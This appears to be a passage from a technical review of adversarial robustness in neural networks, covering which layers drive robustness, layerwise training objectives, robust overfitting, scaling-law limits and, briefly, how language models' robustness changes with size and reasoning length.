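Whether adding layers to the end of a network can make it more robust depends on where in the network the fragility arises. To find out, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG networks and ResNets into six modules each, reset some modules to random weights and retrained only those.

On CIFAR-10, retraining a network's early modules on adversarial images made it robust, but retraining the late modules on top of ordinarily trained early ones did not. Conversely, retraining just the first two modules of a robust network in the ordinary way removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy. In a finer test on an 18-layer ResNet, the benefit of retraining levelled off after the first seven layers, and no single layer was responsible for it.

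A likely reason is that later layers receive only what earlier ones pass on. If the first layers turn altered pictures of a cat and a dog into similar lists of numbers, further layers cannot reliably separate them. Siddiqui and Breuel found that in a ResNet-50, the outputs for attacked pictures were already clearly different from those for ordinary pictures after the first block, and that the two groups hardly overlapped by the fourth.

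Xie and Yuille found the same asymmetry on ImageNet. They kept the filters of an adversarially trained network and readjusted only its batch normalisation on unaltered images. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they kept the filters of an ordinary network and readjusted its batch normalisation on adversarial images, accuracy under attack stayed at 0%.

The boundary between early and late layers varies. On ImageNet, Siddiqui and Breuel found that the middle modules mattered too. They suggest that the first modules hold too few of the parameters to provide robustness alone on such a large task. This result is less certain because their ImageNet training used a one-step attack. The general pattern, that early layers matter more for robustness than late ones, fits the finding that blocks in the first two stages of WRN-34-10 help while blocks in the last stage hurt.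 It also means that adding new layers on top of a non-robust network is about the least promising way to make it robust.

### A target for every layer

Extra layers may do more if each has its own objective. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time and freeze each layer before starting the next. For every layer they add up the squared distances between the outputs for examples of different classes, $d_F$, and for examples of the same class, $d_B$. The layer then minimises

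$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right| + \beta L_{\text{CE}},$$

where *α* is a target ratio slightly above 1, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss of a temporary classifier attached to that layer, and *β* is its weight. Training includes no attacked pictures.

The experiments used three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 × 28 greyscale. Classification from the third layer was more accurate than from the first, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. A network of the same kind trained in the ordinary way was not robust.

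This is one of the few results in which robustness increases from layer to layer, but the evidence is limited. The main tests are the one-step attack and random noise. The units use the tanh function, which is nearly flat for large inputs, so masked gradients could account for some of the apparent robustness. The comparison is also between layers of one network, so it doesn't show that a network with six such layers would be more robust than one with three.

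### Robust on old pictures, fragile on new ones

Adversarially trained networks, such as Yang and colleagues', are far more robust on their training images than on new ones. The theorems on network size cannot establish whether this gap comes from too few parameters or too few training examples.

Too few examples can produce such a gap. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described a task that takes many more examples to learn robustly than accurately. The following calculation, which is not theirs, uses a small version of that task. Each input has 10,000 values. The centre of the positive class is a list of +1s and −1s, and the centre of the negative class is the same list with the signs flipped. Each example is its class's centre plus normal noise with standard deviation 5 on each value. A linear classifier uses a single positive example as its weights.

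On a new positive example, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,000, and the classifier then gets nearly every new example wrong. The training example scores about 260,000 because its noise is also in the weights, so the same attack doesn't change its classification. The classifier is therefore robust only on the example it learned from. Using the average of 25 examples as the weights cancels most of the noise. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, so the classifier is also robust on new examples.

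Real networks also lose robustness on new pictures if training goes on too long, an effect called robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues reported in 2020. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a 66-million-parameter network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.2% at its best point in training to 46.1% at the end, while its clean accuracy fell by only half a point. A VGG network with 9 million parameters lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy, so the effect is not limited to very large networks. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the late decline comes mainly from less stable predictions, with little change in clean accuracy.

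More data largely removes the problem. With TRADES, the 66-million-parameter network fell from 51.8% at its best to 48.5% at the end of training. With a related method that adds 500,000 pictures labelled by another network, it peaked at 61.0% and finished at 60.9%. Both methods used the same architecture, so the network could already represent the more robust function but lacked the examples to learn it. The nine-point improvement is about as large as the one Wu and colleagues obtained by making a narrow network ten times as wide and retuning *λ*.

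### How far scaling can go

Size and data both help, so a natural next step is to increase both. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from network size, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic ones. They used these formulas to decide how to divide their computation, and trained a residual network with 94 layers and 16 times the usual width. It reached 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, almost three points above the previous record.

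The fitted curves flatten at about 90% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the pictures no longer showed their original class, so a classifier would have to disagree with people to get a perfect score against attacks of this size.

Neither figure is precise, because the curves extrapolate from 74% to a level that no network has come near, and the human study was small. Still, scaling alone seems to be a slow route to robustness. The formulas use total network size, so they don't isolate the effect of depth.

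A method called MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 score to 75.3% by suppressing small variations inside networks that were already trained. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it raised the best score from 59.6% to 62.1%. Suppressing these variations can also hide useful gradients from an attack, so these gains deserve more caution than gains from training. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues judged that networks were still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work.

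### Language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger language models were also not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers is closer to adding depth, because each further step of reasoning is another pass through all the layers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, reported that longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more resistant to many attacks, but not all. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models when the reasoning was hidden, but longer reasoning made them less robust when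 attackers had access to the intermediate steps.
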